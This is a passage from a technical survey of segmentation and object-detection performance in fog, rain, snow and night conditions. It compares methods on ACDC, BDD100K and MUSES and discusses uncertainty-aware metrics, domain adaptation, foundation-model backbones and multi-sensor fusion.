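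The scoring may explain why these results seem to contradict those on Dark Zurich, where all four networks improved by 2 to 3 points when they could declare pixels invalid. Those gains were measured at each network's best threshold, while AUIoU averages over good and bad thresholds. An invented example shows how much averaging can lower the score. Suppose a sidewalk covers 100 pixels. A network labels 80 readable ones correctly with confidence 0.7 and mislabels 20 unreadable ones with confidence 0.3, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups perfectly.

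| Threshold | What the network declares invalid | Uncertainty-aware IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | Nothing | 80% |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | The 20 unreadable pixels | 100% |
| Above 0.7 | All 100 pixels | 20% |

With evenly spaced thresholds, the average is 70%. If the network had given full confidence everywhere, it would have scored 80%. A low AUIoU can therefore mean that the confidence values are on the wrong scale, even if they are in the right order. The order matters more for a car, which would use one well-chosen threshold.

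The annotators' masks raised the night score by 7.9 points, but the rain and snow scores by only 1.5 each. Identifying unreadable pixels would thus help a network most at night. Part of that gain comes from the measure itself, though, which gives as much credit for correctly marking an unreadable pixel invalid as for a correct label.

### Weather, camera and place

HRNet scored 45.1 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes, but the weather may not account for all of the drop. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that recording in Switzerland rules out location as a cause, because Cityscapes also comes from central Europe. Swiss streets are closer to German ones than Taipei's are. But the two datasets also used different cameras, which the argument doesn't address.

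The camera and location stay much the same across ACDC's four conditions. If they lower HRNet's score by about the same amount in each, they can account for at most the 35.6 points it lost in rain, the mildest condition. HRNet lost 59.8 points at night, so at least 24 of those would come from darkness and whatever else makes the night scenes harder. This estimate is rough because the effects of several shifts don't simply add up, and it sets no minimum for the effect of camera and location.

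The cross-condition results suggest that this effect could be large. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes and 59.2 after training on ACDC's night images. Training on ACDC's rain images instead gave 46.0, which closes 61% of that gap, and training on its fog images closed 46%. The rain and fog images share their camera, country and annotators with the night images, and the network may have improved by adjusting to these. But any kind of bad weather may teach a network to rely less on clean textures and sharp edges, which would also help in the dark.

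Later night tests by Sakaridis, Bruggemann and colleagues give an idea of how much place and camera can matter when it is dark in all the images. They adapted a network from Cityscapes to Dark Zurich with their method, CISS, and then tested it on night images from other datasets without further training:

| Night test set | Recorded in | Images | CISS mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark Zurich test | Switzerland | 151 | 60.7 |
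| ACDC night test | Switzerland | 500 | 62.1 |
| BDD100K night | United States | 87 | 41.8 |

The network did as well on ACDC as on the dataset it had adapted to, and about 20 points worse on the American images in BDD100K. Part of that gap is an artefact of the small test set. CISS scored zero on trains and motorcycles in BDD100K, as did almost every other method compared. Without those two classes, it scores 61.3 on ACDC and 46.7 on BDD100K, a gap of about 15 points. The remaining gap may come from the streets, the cameras or the labels. It also gives a rough upper limit for the effect of ACDC's own change of country, since moving from Germany to Switzerland is a much smaller change than moving to the United States.

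The revised ACDC allows a better test because its 1,503 labelled clear images show the same streets as the bad-weather images, through the same camera. *A novel unsupervised domain adaptation method for semantic segmentation models*, the page that accompanies the CISS code, lists a CISS score of 78.1 on ACDC's clear test images and 69.6 on the bad-weather ones. Bad weather thus lowers CISS's score by about 8.5 points when the camera and region stay the same.

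These two scores don't show how much of HRNet's drop the weather caused, because CISS had first adapted to unlabelled ACDC images, clear ones for the clear test and bad-weather ones for the other. It could therefore adjust to the camera and streets, and in the second case to the weather too. The clear images aren't especially difficult, though, since a network can score 78.1 on them without having seen any of their labels.

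Testing a model trained only on Cityscapes on the clear images would give a much more direct answer. If HRNet scored 78, the camera and place would account for only about 2 of its 45 lost points. If it scored 60, they would account for about 20 and the weather for about 25. Separating the effect of the camera from that of the place would require another recording, either of Swiss streets with the Cityscapes camera or of German streets with ACDC's camera.

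## Segmentation scores on real bad-weather images, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, the best adaptation method on ACDC scored 45.7 mIoU, while HRNet scored 75.0 after training with ACDC's labels. In 2026, *ICM* reports 75.7 on the same test images without training on any bad-weather labels. Most of the rise came from better ways of training networks on predicted labels and from starting with better pretrained networks.

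### Training on predicted labels

DAFormer (2022) set the pattern for most later methods. It uses a transformer and self-training, in which a network learns from predicted labels on unlabelled images. A second copy of the network, called the teacher, makes these predictions. ICM keeps this arrangement and updates the teacher after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

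Here $\theta$ stands for a network's weights, and the student is the network being trained. The teacher's weights change slowly, so a few misleading images hardly affect its labels.

The teacher's labels are still sometimes wrong, especially in the dark. These methods therefore weight its labels by the share of pixels in an image that it predicts with high confidence. If that share is 60%, its labels count 0.6 times as much as true ones. Like HeuSCM, these methods also paste classes from Cityscapes images into the unlabelled ones, so part of every mixed image has correct labels. They also train more often on Cityscapes images that contain rare classes.

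An earlier method, DACS, pasted classes in this way but used the older DeepLabv2 network. It scores 41.2 on ACDC, while DAFormer scores about 55. DAFormer's transformer probably explains much of this difference, but DAFormer also changed the training.

Two extensions of DAFormer raised the score further. HRDA (2022) combines a coarse view of a large area with a detailed view of a smaller one, and scores 68.0. MIC (2023) scores 70.4. It hides patches of the image from the student but not from the teacher, so the student must infer the hidden parts from their surroundings.

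Self-training can also make a network worse. *MC-PanDA++* (2026) tests it on panoptic segmentation, where earlier adaptation work had tested bad weather only on Foggy Cityscapes. On ACDC's real images, plain self-training scored 5.5 points of panoptic quality below a network without adaptation, while the full method, which gives less weight to uncertain predictions, scored 6.8 points above it. On MUSES, another real dataset, plain self-training improved the score by 7.3 points and the full method by 10.6.

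### Using the paired clear images

Refign (2023) also uses the clear image that ACDC pairs with each bad-weather image. As its full title indicates, it aligns the two images and refines the predictions, much as MGCDA did with daytime images of Zurich. Wang and colleagues, who developed HeuSCM, list class scores for DAFormer and HRDA with and without Refign:

| Class (IoU on ACDC test) | DAFormer | DAFormer with Refign | HRDA | HRDA with Refign | ICM |
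| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 56.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
| Sidewalk | 45.4 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 75.7 | 83.5 |
| Vegetation | 69.5 | 86.9 | 74.2 | 88.2 | 78.1 |
| Sky | 45.8 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 96.1 | 77.4 |
| Person | 57.1 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 77.2 |
| Rider | 28.2 | 39.3 | 45.7 | 50.8 | 60.4 |
| All 19 classes (mIoU) | 55.3 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 72.1 | 75.7 |

Sky and road account for over 40% of Refign's 10.2-point gain with DAFormer, probably because they are in the same place in the clear image, while the people and cars are different. With HRDA, which already did well on road, the gain was only 4.1 points, and the score for people fell slightly.

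HeuSCM builds on Refign and scores 72.9 with HRDA, 0.8 points more than Refign alone. With DeepLabv2, it beats Refign by 10.7 points on the test images but by only 0.3 on the validation images. Refign's sky score with DeepLabv2 is 93.3 on the validation images but 38.5 on the test images, so the large test gain mostly reflects Refign's failure on those images rather than a general strength of HeuSCM.

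*Ultra* (2026) reports 73.0 with HRDA and, like Wang and colleagues, calls its result the state of the art. Both results are below the 73.8 that *ICM* lists for WA2Net, a 2025 method, though differences this small may not mean much.

### How ICM reached 75.7

ICM was designed to stop networks from confusing surfaces that look alike in bad weather, such as a wet sidewalk and a road. It divides an image into an 8 by 8 grid and finds patches that are mostly one background class, such as sidewalk. A patch is confusing if the teacher's two most likely classes have similar probabilities there. ICM then copies pixels from the clearer sidewalk patches into the more confusing ones, but only where both are labelled sidewalk. The correct labels don't change, so the student should give the same answer as before.

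In an ablation on the validation images, this raised a DAFormer-style network's score from 62.6 to 64.5, averaged over three training runs. Copying pixels between different classes lowered the score to 60.5, even though the labels changed to match.

More than three of the 5.3 points between the original MIC and ICM come from the new pretrained backbone. ICM replaces MIC's backbone with DINOv3, a vision foundation model pretrained on web images. When MIC was given the same backbone, it scored only 1.3 to 2.0 points below ICM.

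ICM, which doesn't use the paired clear images, scores nearly 19 points lower on sky than HRDA with Refign, although its overall score is higher. Matching Refign's sky score would raise ICM's mIoU by another point. *ICM* suggests that the method is less effective in very dark scenes, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart, and that its gains come mainly from fog and snow.

The result also relies slightly on bad-weather labels, because the ICM researchers used the labelled validation images to choose their settings. Passing HRNet's 75.0 doesn't mean that labels are now useless, because HRNet is an older network. A DINOv3 network trained with ACDC's labels would be a fairer oracle.

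Shen (2025), in *FRIEREN*, gives such a comparison for a smaller foundation model. Shen started from CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, and trained it on Cityscapes:

| Training of the CLIP-based network | Tested on | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes labels | Cityscapes | 81.9 |
| Cityscapes labels | ACDC | 61.9 |
| The same, then self-training on unlabelled ACDC images | ACDC | 66.1 |
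| The same, then ACDC labels | ACDC | 77.9 |

Self-training closed only 26% of the gap to the oracle, so labels still helped this network a great deal. Without any training on bad weather, the network scores 20 points lower on ACDC than on Cityscapes. HRNet, which has almost the same Cityscapes score, lost 45 points, so this drop has more than halved.

### Foundation models without bad-weather training

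Domain generalization methods train without any ACDC images, even unlabelled ones. Shen cites an ACDC score of 77.9 for one such method, VLTSeg, which is higher than ICM's score. Shen attributes VLTSeg's lead over FRIEREN to a larger backbone, a better decoder (the part that turns features into class labels) and higher-resolution training. At 512 by 512 pixels, VLTSeg scores 59.8. The two VLTSeg versions may differ in more than resolution, but the 18-point gap between them is larger than most gaps between methods.

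VLTSeg trains all the weights of its pretrained network. Other methods freeze the foundation model (leave its weights unchanged) and train only a small part that adapts its features to street scenes. This preserves what the model learned about other places and weather, which training on 2,975 clear-weather images of mostly German streets could erase. Rein, an early method of this kind, adds small adapters to the frozen network. The adapters in Shen's version have 1.7 million trainable weights.

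FADA also keeps the foundation model but separates its features into coarse and fine patterns (low and high frequencies), much as FDA did with images. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to two frozen models. Its method, SIFR, takes information about meaning from CLIP and about shape from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A small trained module combines the two and learns which frequencies to strengthen or weaken.

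SIFR then corrects the decoder's features for the overall look of the image. It calculates the mean $\mu_{\text{low}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{low}}$ of each feature from the low frequencies only, and applies them to the full feature $D$:

$$\tilde D = \frac{D - \mu_{\text{low}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a feature has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear weather, and fog changes these to 5 and 1. A point on a car with the value 8 in clear weather and 6 in fog then gets the value 1 both times. Unlike FDA, SIFR needs no images of the new weather for this.

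Bai and colleagues tested these additions by training on Cityscapes and averaging the scores on BDD100K and Mapillary. Their network scored 70.9 without the frequency steps and 73.0 with them. Among the methods they compared that use an older ResNet backbone, the best scored 56.4. Frequency processing therefore explains only a small part of the progress, most of which comes from stronger pretrained networks and decoders.

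### Progress in each condition

Bai and colleagues also compare methods trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC:

| Method | Year | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBN-Net | 2018 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| RobustNet | 2021 | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| WildNet | 2022 | 41.2 | 12.7 | 34.2 | 28.4 |
| HGFormer | 2023 | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |
| CMFormer | 2024 | 77.8 | 33.7 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
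| Rein | 2024 | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| FADA | 2024 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| SIFR | 2026 | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

From RobustNet to SIFR, the score rose by 33.6 points at night, 25.5 in snow, 19.4 in fog and 18.2 in rain. The night score rose the most but is still the lowest by 16 points. Much of its improvement came before the foundation models, as HGFormer already scored 52.7 at night, and the night score has risen only two points since Rein.

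The overall trend is probably real, but several details in the table are doubtful. WildNet does slightly better than RobustNet on BDD100K and Mapillary in the same paper, yet scores 12 to 23 points lower in every ACDC condition. The WildNet row may come from a different experiment, perhaps one with other training data.

The table also doesn't make clear whether the scores are for ACDC's 2,000 test images or its 406 validation images, and rows from different papers may not all use the same set. The 2018 method's score of 63.8 in fog is suspiciously high. DeepLabv3+ scored close to that method at night and in rain on the test images in 2021, but only 45.7 in fog. If the table uses the validation images, each condition has only about 100, and SIFR's half-point lead over FADA at night is too small to show that SIFR is better.

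The systems in the table also differ in pretraining. RobustNet has a ResNet backbone, Rein and FADA each use one vision foundation model, and SIFR uses two. The table can therefore show that newer systems do better, but not which part of a system is responsible.

Comparing these results with the adaptation scores needs some care because the average of four condition scores isn't the same as the mIoU over all images together. Leta and colleagues list both for networks trained with ACDC labels. RefineNet, for example, averages 64.0 over the four conditions and scores 65.3 over all images. A class that is rare and badly recognised at night, such as trucks, affects the score less when all images count together. SIFR averages 72.8 over the four conditions, so its score over all images might be about 74, if the test sets are comparable. That is close to ICM's 75.7, although SIFR was not trained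 on ACDC.

### Why night still trails

Part of the night gap remains even when networks train with labels. After training on all of ACDC, HRNet still scored at least nine points lower at night than in any other condition. Many dark pixels cannot be identified without the clear image but still count in the score, so a network has to infer their classes from their surroundings.

Night also changes an image less evenly than most fog does. A headlight may overexpose one patch of road and leave the next one black. SIFR's normalization uses one mean and one standard deviation per feature for the whole image, so it can correct an overall loss of brightness better than a pattern of bright and dark patches. This may explain its small gain at night, though Bai and colleagues didn't test it.

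### Scores in other places

BDD100K and Mapillary change the streets and cameras as well as the weather, and BDD100K's many labelling errors at night may hold its scores down. Jeon, Hong and Byun (2025), in *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, tested their method, DPMFormer, with two sizes of pretrained network. DPMFormer adjusts the text description of each class to suit the image, so that "a car" becomes something closer to "a car at night". These are scores after training on Cityscapes:

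| Method | Pretrained network | BDD100K | Mapillary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RobustNet | ResNet | 50.7 | 58.6 |
| TQDM | Smaller CLIP | 50.5 | 65.7 |
| DPMFormer | Smaller CLIP | 54.8 | 67.7 |
| TQDM | Larger CLIP (EVA02) | 64.7 | 76.2 |
| DPMFormer | Larger CLIP (EVA02) | 64.2 | 76.7 |
| FADA | Vision foundation model | 65.1 | 75.9 |
| SIFR | CLIP and DINOv2 | 67.6 | 78.5 |

The larger network raises the scores of both TQDM and DPMFormer by 9 to 14 points. On BDD100K, DPMFormer leads TQDM with the smaller network but not with the larger one.

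DPMFormer also trains on simulated changes in colour, blur and noise. In a separate experiment with training images from a video game, these changes alone raised the average score on real streets from 55.0 to 55.4. Training the network to give the same answer with and without the changes raised the score further to 56.2, and adding the adjusted class descriptions raised it to 58.1.

Papers report different scores even for established methods. Bai and colleagues give Rein 63.5 on BDD100K and 74.0 on Mapillary, while Jeon and colleagues give it 65.0 and 72.3. WildNet's Mapillary score is 58.8 in one paper and 41.7 in the other. The 41.7 is probably a copying error, because it also appears as WildNet's BDD100K score in Jeon and colleagues' results for networks trained on the video game.

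### Bad weather in the pretraining data

The web images used to train these foundation models very probably include some bad-weather scenes, and even a tiny share could matter. DINOv3's web collection has about 1.7 billion images. If one in 100,000 showed a road in fog, rain, snow or darkness, that would be 17,000 images, about four times the number of labelled bad-weather images in ACDC.

*ICM* states that DINOv3's training data contain far fewer bad-weather images than clear ones, but gives no count. The bad-weather images would have no pixel labels, so training on them would be more like unsupervised adaptation than training with an oracle's labels. SIFR may therefore score close to ICM on ACDC partly because its foundation models were already trained on bad-weather images.

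Pretraining on many web images evidently isn't enough by itself, though. The smaller CLIP network was also pretrained on them, but TQDM, which is built on it, scores no higher on BDD100K than RobustNet. To measure how much the bad-weather images contribute, researchers would have to remove them from the collection, pretrain the same network again and compare the two versions on ACDC.

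## Object detection and multi-sensor tests in bad weather, to 2026

ACDC's segmentation scores don't show whether a network can tell objects apart, which a car must do to brake for particular vehicles and people. Bad weather can interfere with this in several ways.

### How detectors fail

Distant objects matter more in detection than in segmentation. If one car is 10 m away and an identical one is 50 m away, the near car covers 25 times as many pixels. A segmentation network that misses the far car therefore loses only about 4% of the car pixels, while a detector that misses it loses half the cars.

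Detectors can also find the right pixels but group them into the wrong objects. If fog blurs the gap between two parked cars, a detector may draw one box around both. This box overlaps each car with an IoU of just under 0.5, so at the common threshold of 0.5 it counts as one false alarm and two missed cars. The same mistake barely lowers a segmentation score.

The opposite error is to draw two boxes on one object. Many detectors propose overlapping boxes and then delete those that overlap too much with a more confident one, a step called non-maximum suppression. Teeti, Musat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vision in adverse weather* that drops on a lens can hide objects or distort their shapes. If a drop hides the middle of a bus, the boxes on its two visible ends may not overlap enough for the detector to delete either, so it counts the bus as two objects.

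Driving software can't react to every weak detection, so it discards boxes below a confidence cut-off. Suppose a detector finds ten cars in clear weather, all with confidence above 0.5, and fog lowers four of them to 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, the software discards those four. But average precision (AP) uses confidence only to rank the boxes, so it may not change at all if the four still rank above every false alarm. A good AP in fog therefore doesn't guarantee that a cut-off chosen in clear weather still works.

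### Night and rain in BDD100K

BDD100K has many more night images for detection than for segmentation. Sakaridis and colleagues put the share at 40% of the detection images and only 3% of the segmentation images. *Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) reports that 8.0% of BDD100K's images show rain and 8.9% show snow. The dataset is therefore useful for testing detectors in rain, in snow and at night, but it has too few foggy images to test them in fog.

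The Faster R-CNN detector that Michaelis and colleagues tested on BDD100K lost far more accuracy at night than in rain or snow. They had no detector trained on night scenes for comparison, so the 8.5-point drop from day to night includes any difficulty that such training would not remove.

### Finding individual objects in ACDC

The revised ACDC allowed such tests in all four conditions with careful labels. Annotators converted the existing pixel labels into outlines, then split or merged them until each person or vehicle had its own. This took another 0.6 hours per image.

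Sakaridis and colleagues tested four networks that outline each object. The two in the table are HTC, which refines its boxes and outlines in several linked stages, and DetectoRS, which builds on HTC. The scores are AP for the outlines, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The score before each arrow comes from training on Cityscapes, and the score after it from training on all of ACDC's bad-weather training images.

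| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTC | 7.0 → 26.0 | 2.3 → 15.4 | 8.4 → 23.2 | 8.3 → 30.2 | 5.9 → 23.0 |
| DetectoRS | 10.1 → 25.3 | 2.6 → 16.5 | 10.9 → 24.9 | 10.1 → 29.8 | 7.8 → 23.5 |

At night, the four networks trained on Cityscapes find almost nothing. Across all conditions, they reach between 26% and 43% of the scores they get after training on ACDC, compared with between 47% and 69% for the four segmentation networks in the 2021 experiments. The two kinds of score aren't exactly comparable, but the move to ACDC seems to reduce performance more for separating objects than for labelling pixels.

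Rain was the easiest condition for segmentation, but in detection both networks do better in snow and fog than in rain after training on ACDC. The number and size of the objects probably differ between conditions, and these affect detection more than segmentation.

As with HRNet, HTC's advantage depends on the training data. After training on ACDC, it scores 23.0 against 20.7 for the simpler Mask R-CNN, but when both are trained only on Cityscapes, it scores 5.9 against 8.8. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that the links between HTC's stages amplify peculiarities of the training data.

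Even after training on ACDC, Mask R-CNN often draws boxes that fit loosely. Its box AP drops from 43.4 at an overlap threshold of 0.5 to 20.9 at 0.75. Without the same figures for clear images, we can't say how much of this is due to the weather.

Panoptic segmentation results on ACDC depended heavily on the network when it was trained only on Cityscapes. Panoptic-DeepLab scored 4.7 in panoptic quality and Mask2Former scored 37.7. After training on ACDC, both scored around 50, within two points of each other. Panoptic-DeepLab classifies pixels one at a time, while Mask2Former predicts a whole segment together with its class. Sakaridis and colleagues think that predicting whole segments is more robust, but this can't be the full explanation, because K-Net also predicts whole segments and scored only 16.7.

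### Adapting detectors to computed fog and to real weather

Sakaridis and colleagues point out that most research on adapting detectors from clear to bad weather reports results on Foggy Cityscapes. This dataset differs from Cityscapes only in its added fog, so a method has to handle just a change in appearance.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested several of these methods in real weather by adapting detectors from Cityscapes to all four ACDC conditions at once, keeping the settings designed for Foggy Cityscapes. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5 for methods that use the Faster R-CNN detector. The last column also includes riders, motorcycles and bicycles.

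| Method | Person | Car | Truck | Bus | Train | All eight classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source-only | 22.8 | 51.9 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| DA-Faster | 28.0 | 57.0 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 19.8 |
| SADA | 34.2 | 61.8 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 19.7 |
| MIC with SADA | 40.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 25.9 |
| Oracle | 28.7 | 61.8 | 29.8 | 14.8 | 36.1 | 27.7 |

DA-Faster and SADA were much better than the source-only detector on people and cars, by up to 11 points, but much worse on trucks, buses and trains. As a result, their averages over all classes were about a point below the source-only detector's. MIC has the same weakness on large vehicles, but it gained enough on the common classes to have a higher average than the source-only detector.

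All three methods use a discriminator, which, as in segmentation, may do harm when the two sets of images differ in content. German and Swiss streets probably contain different vehicles, but Foggy Cityscapes has exactly the same vehicles as Cityscapes, so it is a poor test for this problem.

MIC also beats the oracle on people by 11 points, but this reflects the oracle's weakness more than MIC's strength. ACDC's training and validation images together contain about 2,500 people, or 1.2 per image. The test images have roughly 2.7 per image, based on the totals Sakaridis and colleagues give. The oracle, trained only on ACDC, therefore has few people to learn from, while MIC also has those in Cityscapes.

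Two methods built on another detector, FCOS, did little better. They raised its average from 20.9 to 22.0 and 22.4, while the oracle scored 30.6.

In *DA-RAW*, Jeon, Seo and Min (2023) divide the problem of adapting to rain and snow into a style gap (the overall look of the images) and a weather gap (the corruption the weather causes). They argue that earlier adaptation methods didn't explicitly address the corruption.

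Results on real fog alone are harder to find. Wizwand's leaderboard *Domain Adaptive Object Detection on ACDC (test)* lists a 2025 method called DT-G at 68.6 in fog, 56.8 in snow, 39.0 in rain and 36.4 at night. The leaderboard labels these only as "scores", so comparing them with the AP values above would be unwise. Scores for a second method, AT, follow the same order, and for both methods the rain score is far closer to the night score than to the fog score, so a method tested only on fog may not have been tested in the harder conditions.

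### Automatic labels from a five-camera car

Labelling ACDC took thousands of hours. In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) tried to avoid this work by having a large model label the images for a small one.

Gohari and colleagues' research car has five cameras that together cover the full surroundings at 2880 by 1860 pixels. It drove four routes (campus, highway, residential and rural), each in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. An additional campus drive in good light brought the total to 25 scenarios. After trimming the recordings and keeping two frames a second, the team had 156,345 images. They labelled 750 by hand for testing, with 30 from each scenario and equal numbers from each camera. The labelled images contain 3,169 objects in eight classes, and 60% of the objects are cars.

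They compared three detectors that had not trained on any of these images. YOLOv8 is small and fast enough for a car. Co-DETR is a large transformer. SAM3 is a vision foundation model that finds whatever a text prompt names. These are their mAP scores averaged over the four routes, with overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
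| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| All six | 34.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 |

All three detectors performed worst in darkness, which accounts for most of SAM3's lead over Co-DETR. Without the unlit drives, SAM3 scores 58.4 and Co-DETR 57.7. The road mattered more than the weather for YOLOv8, which averaged 43.6 on the rural route and 24.3 on the highway. All three had their lowest score on the unlit highway, and Gohari and colleagues attribute this to motion blur combined with the lack of contrast.

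Individual scenarios have too few images to support firm conclusions. SAM3 scored 49.6 on the campus in good light and 68.9 on the same campus in fog. Fog can't have raised the score, so the 30 foggy images must have been easier in other ways.

Gohari and colleagues then ran SAM3 on the unlabelled images and trained YOLOv8 further on the boxes it produced. This raised YOLOv8's average from 34.2 to 50.2, closing about 73% of the gap to SAM3, without slowing the detector. The gain was 28.7 points in highway fog and was largest, at 32.7 points, in direct sunlight on the residential route. The original YOLOv8 had mostly detected near, well-lit objects and missed distant, hidden or dark ones, many of which the retrained version detected. The retrained version also avoided one of SAM3's errors, the false detection of a car in the fog.

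The gain would probably be smaller in a new place. The 750 test images were kept out of training, but they come from the same drives as the training images, and neighbouring frames half a second away were probably used in training. YOLOv8 could have learned these streets and cameras as well as the weather. No version was trained only on good-light images from the same car, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training on bad conditions.

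Gohari and colleagues discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5 before calculating mAP, which normally includes low-confidence boxes. If YOLOv8 detected a car in fog with a confidence of 0.4, the car counted as missed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from higher confidence in objects the model could already find. This is a real improvement for a vehicle with a fixed cut-off, but a developer could get the same effect by lowering the cut-off, which would also produce more false alarms.

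### MUSES

Gohari and colleagues conclude that cameras alone aren't enough in the worst conditions and need support from lidar or radar. Testing this requires a dataset with all these sensors and detailed labels. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024), in *MUSES*, recorded one in Switzerland between November 2022 and July 2023. Unlike ACDC, MUSES also has fog, rain and snow at night:

| Labelled scenes | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
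| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 500 | 333 | 334 | 333 |
| Night | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The recording car carried four sensors besides its positioning system:

| Sensor | Rate | Range or resolution | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 30 Hz | 1920 by 1080 pixels | Fine detail |
| Lidar | 10 Hz | 200 m, 75,000 points per scan | Works in the dark |
| Radar | 4 Hz | 330 m | Works in any weather |
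| Event camera | Continuous | 1280 by 720 pixels | Copes with very bright and very dark areas |

An event camera records when the brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking pictures. This lets it react very quickly, but rain and darkness can fill the signal with noise.

The cameras sat in a waterproof box behind a clear window. Brödermann and colleagues coated the window and the lidar's cover with a water repellent and wiped them regularly. Some images still have drops on them, but a car in ordinary use would probably have dirtier sensors.

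Annotators labelled the camera images rather than the lidar scans, because in bad weather the lidar can miss distant cars that are still visible in the image. As with ACDC, they worked from the image alone in the first round. In the second, they corrected and added to the labels using a brightened version of the image, the lidar and event data, neighbouring frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place. Each image took 4.6 hours on average, split evenly between the two rounds.

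The MUSES labels record uncertainty about both the class of a pixel and the object it belongs to. At the blurred edge between two parked cars, for example, an annotator may know that a pixel shows a car but not which one. ACDC's invalid regions cover only uncertainty about the class. MUSES has a score, average uncertainty-aware panoptic quality, that also rewards a network for low confidence about which object a pixel belongs to where the annotators were unsure.

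The 2,500 scenes are split into 1,500 for training, 250 for validation and 750 for testing, and no place appears in more than one set. The conditions are spread evenly over the three sets, so each kind of night weather has only about 75 test images.

### Panoptic quality in two parts

The main score for MUSES is panoptic quality (PQ), which can be written as a product:

$$PQ = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \text{IoU}}{TP}}_{\text{SQ}} \times \underbrace{\frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}}_{\text{RQ}}$$

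Segmentation quality (SQ) is the average overlap of the matched segments. Recognition quality (RQ) depends on how many segments the network matched, missed or falsely reported. Suppose a network matches six of the ten cars on a foggy street with an average IoU of 0.8, misses the other four and reports two that don't exist. Then SQ is 0.8, RQ is $6/(6+1+2) = 0.67$, and PQ is $0.8 \times 0.67 = 0.53$. The outlines are fairly good, and the missed cars lower PQ the most.

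### The URVIS 2026 challenge

*Adverse-to-the-eXtreme Panoptic Segmentation* (Wang, Peyratout and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that used MUSES. Seventeen participants registered and four teams reached the final, with six days and at most five attempts on the private test labels. The ranking gave clear daytime images half the weight of all others. The table shows the ordinary PQ and includes two existing methods, CAFuser and Mask2Former, for comparison.

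| Method | Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAFuser | All four | 61.4 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 57.3 |
| wg (adapted CAFuser) | All four | 58.0 | 50.2 | 57.9 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 52.8 |
| michele24 | Camera, lidar | 50.6 | 44.3 | 48.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 | 45.4 |
| Mask2Former | Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 49.3 | 39.4 |
| eliet | Camera | 49.3 | 44.5 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 50.4 | 42.2 |
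| mljp | Camera | 40.3 | 35.0 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 30.4 |

The three camera-only methods lost between 8.2 and 12.5 points from day to night, while the three with other sensors lost between 2.2 and 4.1. The network from team michele24 scored no better than the camera-only Mask2Former by day, but it was 6 points ahead at night and 2 points behind in fog. One would expect this pattern from adding a lidar, which emits its own light but works poorly in fog, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

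The teams differed more in how well they found segments than in how well they outlined them. Weighted recognition quality (RQ) fell from 65.7 for the first-placed team to 45.6 for the last, while weighted segmentation quality (SQ) fell only from 76.6 to 68.3.

The last-placed team, mljp, trained first on clear daytime images and then on all conditions. The second step raised its panoptic quality (PQ) across all conditions by 20 points.

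### Why joining the sensors was not enough

Two teams, mljp and eliet, tried simple ways of adding lidar, but none beat the camera alone, so both submitted camera-only networks. mljp projected the lidar points onto the image and added their depth, height and density to each pixel as extra channels alongside colour. eliet added data from all the non-camera sensors in this way, and also tried processing each sensor separately and combining the features later, by averaging them or with an attention module.

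Wang and colleagues think that projecting the lidar data onto the image loses much of its 3D information. The network then receives the lidar data as a few extra image channels, mostly empty, with no indication of where the data is reliable.

michele24 gave the lidar a more limited role. Its features only rescale and shift the image features, and a learned gate, a value between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they do so at each point. The network also receives a mask showing where there are any lidar points at all. This gave a modest improvement over the same team's camera-only version.

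CAFuser goes further by adjusting the fusion to the conditions:

1. It computes a condition token from the camera image. This is a list of numbers that summarises the weather and light.
2. During training, it compares the token with written descriptions of the conditions and pulls matching pairs together, so that the token for a snowy night ends up close to the text describing one.
3. One shared backbone processes all the sensors, and a small adapter for each sensor converts its features into a common form.
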